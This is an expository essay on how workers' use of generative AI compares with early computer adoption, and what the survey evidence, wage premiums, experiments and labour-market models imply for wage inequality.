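These estimates measure the effect of experience only if workers who are keen on new technology are no more likely than others to have jobs with tasks suited to AI. That is doubtful, since people who like new software may choose jobs that involve a lot of it. The test of private use has a further weakness, because someone who writes for a living may also write more at home and so have more use for AI there.

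Comparing people in the same detailed occupation would reduce the problem of job choice. When Bick and colleagues do this in the cross-task test, the estimated effect of a 10-point rise falls to 1.3 points, with a standard error of 3.4 points. This result is compatible with both no effect and the larger estimates. They call the estimate unreliable because people in the same detailed occupation do such similar tasks that the instrument hardly varies.

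The instrumental-variable evidence for learning therefore comes mainly from comparing people in different jobs, but the puzzle is why people in the same job differ. Employer training is also only weakly related to AI use, which doesn't support the learning explanation. However, people may learn more by using AI than from courses, and employers may direct training at staff who haven't started using it. Following the same workers over time would be a stronger test, especially if some gained access to AI for reasons unrelated to their own interest in it.

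## What the pattern implies for inequality

Wage inequality in the United States grew as computers spread through workplaces in the 1980s. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Bick and colleagues observe that generative AI use, like early computer use, is more common among younger, better-educated and better-paid workers. They call this "notable because the PC revolution was followed by rising labor market inequality". They don't predict that AI will have the same effect, and they cite the economist David Autor as one of the scholars who argue that it could reduce inequality.

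In the February 2025 version, Bick and colleagues changed the emphasis. They call it notable that AI has spread as fast as computers did, and they write that computers "led to" rising inequality, a stronger claim than the earlier "followed by". They add that AI's long-run effects remain uncertain. Some press coverage of the September version made a stronger claim than the paper did. VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* states in a heading that AI adoption "mirrors the trend of rising workplace inequality".

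The published version probably omits the comparison. In the abstract of a June 2025 draft, Bick, Blandin and Deming still wrote that AI and computers had very similar early users at work. They cut that sentence from the abstract in the October 2025 revision and did not restore it in the published one. They also removed Autor's paper and the main studies of computers and wages from the published reference list. Changed results are probably not why, since they say that reweighting left the qualitative patterns intact.

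In the September 2024 and February 2025 versions, Bick, Blandin and Deming don't explain how unequal use would lead to unequal pay. An argument to that effect needs four premises:

- Early AI users resemble early computer users.
- Computers raised inequality, and AI affects work in a similar way.
- People gain from using AI.
- The gains go mainly to people who were already better off.

### Early users of computers and AI

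The CPS first asked about computers in October 1984, three years after IBM released its personal computer. A quarter of workers then used a computer for their jobs, close to the 26.5% who used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. Bick and colleagues compare the users of the two technologies, using the AI rates from before the reweighting.

| Group | Computer use at work, 1984 | AI use at work, 2024 |
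| --- | --- | --- |
| No bachelor's degree | 20.2% | 18.1% |
| Bachelor's degree | 42.5% | 36.2% |
| Graduate degree | 42.3% | 41.1% |
| Age 18–29 | 24.8% | 28.7% |
| Age 30–39 | 29.5% | 31.0% |
| Age 40–49 | 24.6% | 30.5% |
| Age 50–64 | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Men | 21.6% | 29.1% |
| Women | 29.6% | 23.5% |

The match is very close for education. In both years, workers with a bachelor's degree were about twice as likely to be users as workers without one. The match is looser for age. Bick and colleagues write that workers under 50 were "much more likely" to use either technology, but computer use was about a fifth lower in the oldest group than among workers in their forties, while AI use was more than two fifths lower.

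Men use generative AI at work more than women do, the reverse of the gender gap in computer use in 1984. Women led then because so many of them were secretaries or did other office work, where nearly half of all workers already used computers. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (*Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, 2024) that AI use is less concentrated in particular occupations, and that the science, technology and management jobs where it is highest employ more men. Because women earn less than men on average, this reversal makes AI look worse for inequality than computers did.

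Computer use in 1984 and AI use in 2024 have a correlation of 0.66 across the twelve broad occupation groups and 0.71 across industries. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few groups. Computer use was far more concentrated, with three occupation groups above 50% and two below 10%, while every group's AI rate was between 15% and 50%. If use brings higher pay, AI should do less than computers did to widen pay gaps between occupations.

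Deming said in the same interview that younger and more educated people are the first to adopt almost every new technology. If he is right, the same pattern for AI is only weak evidence that AI will affect wages as computers did, because technologies with quite different effects on wages would have had similar early users.

### Whether AI affects work as computers did

The standard account of computers and inequality comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, which a programmer can reduce to explicit rules. Many of these tasks belonged to mid-paying jobs. Computers also made analysis and management more productive, which raised demand for graduates. They estimated that such shifts in tasks could explain about 60% of the growth in relative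 demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998.

Card and DiNardo (2002) objected that the timing was wrong, because wage inequality rose sharply in the early 1980s but stabilized in the 1990s, even though computers kept improving and spreading. They pointed to other causes, including the fall in the real value of the minimum wage. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) replied that overall measures of inequality hid two trends. In the 1990s the best paid continued to pull away from the middle, while the lowest paid stopped falling behind the middle, as one would expect if computers were replacing middle-paid work.

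Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) find in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market* that occupations with 10 points more computer use in 1984 had about 3.3 points more growth in total pay between 1982 and 1990. Computer use accounts for about 22% of the variation in that growth. This supports the view that occupations with many computer users did well, but it can't show that computers were the reason.

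Even if computers raised inequality, AI might not, because it performs different tasks. When users ranked the tasks AI helped with most, they most often chose writing, followed by administrative work and summarizing or interpreting information. Much of this is the kind of non-routine work that computers made more valuable.

Autor relies on this difference in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). He argues that AI could supply some of the expertise that takes years to acquire, so that people with moderate training could do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers or software engineers. His example is nurse practitioners, who diagnose and prescribe without a medical degree. Such a change would make mid-level training more valuable and elite expertise less scarce.

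The new entrants wouldn't necessarily earn more. In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) model what happens when AI lowers the expertise an occupation requires. More people can then do the job, which pushes its pay down, while higher productivity pushes it up, so pay rises only if the productivity effect is larger.

The 2024 survey is only weak evidence against Autor. Workers without degrees used AI half as often as graduates, so the change he describes had not happened on a large scale less than two years after ChatGPT's release. But he wrote that AI could bring about this change if people designed and used it for that purpose, and early adoption rates don't rule that out.

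### The pay of people who use AI

AI users earn considerably more than similar people who don't use it. Bick and colleagues compared workers of the same sex, age group, education, race, broad occupation and industry, and found that users earned 21 log points more per week. Log points are a unit for proportional differences. They are close to percentages when small but understate larger differences, and the conversion here is

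e^0.21 − 1 = 0.234, or about 23%.

About 15 of the 21 log points come from higher hourly wages (16%) and about 5 from longer hours.

The earnings gap also grows with frequency of use. Bick and colleagues report that people who used AI every workday earned 40% more than non-users, and those who used it on some workdays earned 22% more. Users who hadn't used it in the past week earned no more than non-users. If the 40% is really 40 log points, as the scale of the chart suggests, daily users earned about 49% more.

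Bick and colleagues offer three explanations for the higher wages, which their data cannot separate:

- People in the same occupation do different tasks, and those that benefit most from AI may also pay more.
- More productive workers may adopt new technology sooner.
- AI may make people more productive, and employers may pay them more as a result.

Only the last of these means that people gain from using AI. Economists had the same dispute about computers. Krueger (1993) found that people who used computers at work earned 10 to 15% more than similar people who didn't, and argued that much of this was a return to computer use. DiNardo and Pischke (1997) then found a similar wage difference for computers in German data, but also for calculators, telephones and pencils. Nobody thinks handing out pencils would raise wages, so the pencil result must reflect the kinds of people who use pencils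 and the jobs they do. The computer result could have the same explanation.

The same doubt applies to the AI premium. Bick and colleagues estimate that computer users in 1984 also earned 21 log points more per week, and the two figures would be unlikely to match if each measured the technology's own effect on pay. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that people who used ChatGPT had already tended to earn slightly more than comparable colleagues before its release.

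Users' own estimates of the time they save also suggest that AI can't explain most of the difference. In November 2024 they reported saving 5.4% of their working hours on average. If they spent all that time on extra work and employers paid them for all of it, their hourly pay would rise by about 5%, a third of the 16% difference. This calculation leaves out any improvement in the quality of their work. But some users probably take the saved time as a break, which benefits them without raising their pay.

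### Whether the gains go to people who were already ahead

Reported time savings were larger in better-paid work. Workers in computing, mathematical and management occupations, including those who didn't use AI, saved an average of 2.1 to 2.5% of their hours, compared with 0.4% in personal services. The average across all workers was 1.4%, but it rises to 1.9% when Bick and colleagues weight each hour by the worker's wage, because AI users tend to earn more than average.

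Experiments on people who have access to AI show the reverse pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. The improvement was 34% for new and less skilled agents, and close to zero for the most experienced. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals writing tasks, and again those who had written poorly without ChatGPT improved most. But when Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, it helped owners whose businesses were already doing well and harmed the results of weaker ones.

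Larger gains for less skilled users can still leave their group further behind if few of them use AI. A group's average gain is its adoption rate multiplied by the average gain per user. Suppose that AI raises the output of users without degrees by 20% and that of users with bachelor's degrees by only 12%. At the 2024 adoption rates, the average gains would be

- no degree: 0.181 × 20% = 3.6%
- bachelor's degree: 0.362 × 12% = 4.3%

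Graduates are twice as likely to use AI, so users without degrees would have to gain more than twice as much for the gap in average output to narrow. New support agents did gain more than twice as much as experienced ones, but all the agents did the same job, and Noy and Zhang's participants were all graduates. Neither experiment measured whether people without degrees gain more than graduates.

Unequal adoption would also matter less if it were temporary. Computers are a discouraging precedent, since Bick and colleagues report that early differences in computer use between occupations and industries persisted for decades. AI is cheaper and easier to start using than a computer was in 1984, which should help latecomers. But Deming told the Harvard Gazette that "the spoils" would go to those who learned to harness AI first and best. He was answering a question about business executives, so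 his remark is weak evidence about wages.

Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, argue that AI can narrow differences in performance between workers while moving income towards the owners of scarce assets that AI needs, so workers may not be the main beneficiaries. A survey of workers' AI use can't measure the effect on overall inequality, which in their model depends partly on whether AI is proprietary or a cheap commodity, and on how much of their profits firms share with staff.

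### When AI takes over part of the job

Using AI can give workers an advantage, but the technology can also make their skills less valuable. In their 2026 study of work tasks, Bick and colleagues write that tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value, while complementary tasks it cannot perform tend to gain value. A translator who drafts with AI may finish twice as many pages, but if other translators do the same, clients will pay less per page.

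In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that demand for labour fell in tasks more exposed to AI and machine learning. Their data cover 2010 to 2023, so most of the evidence concerns earlier kinds of AI.

Bick and colleagues include this effect in a model of the whole labour market. Each worker does some generic tasks, which AI can perform, and some that need human judgement. AI users produce more, but as an occupation produces more, the price of its output falls. The model assumes that this price falls by 1% whenever the occupation's output grows by 1.4% more than the economy's. For example, if AI raises output by 3.4% in an occupation and by 2.0% in the economy, the price changes by

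−(3.4 − 2.0) / 1.4 = −1.0%.

Someone in that occupation whose own output hasn't changed earns 1% less. A colleague who produces 6% more with AI earns about 5% more.

Bick and colleagues find that in the six occupation groups with the most AI use, which include computing, management, law and education, about half of workers lose around 1% of their wages and half gain around 5%. In most other occupations, everyone's wages rise. Overall inequality, measured by the variance of the logarithm of wages, increases by 0.9%. This is a small increase, equivalent to a variance of 0.400 rising to 0.404. Differences between occupations and within them contribute similar amounts to it.

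They call these results "very preliminary". In the model, AI never replaces a whole job and nobody changes occupation, which rules out two of the main ways a technology could affect inequality. Different assumptions can also reverse the conclusion. A preprint, *Who Adopts Matters*, applies a different wage model to Bick and colleagues' data and reports that AI compresses wages in the short run.

Workers under 30 use AI about as much as those in their thirties, so they are a useful test of whether using it protects people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. If AI caused that gap, it has harmed some young workers even though their age group uses it heavily.

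Evidence from other countries is less clear. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market was at least part of the cause.

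None of these studies compares young people who use AI with those who don't. Many people in exposed jobs don't use AI, as the low use among clerical staff shows. Young people who use AI may therefore have kept their jobs more often than those who don't. The RPS pay comparison can't settle this because it covers only people in work. It leaves out graduates whom no firm hires because AI now does the junior tasks, even if they use AI well.
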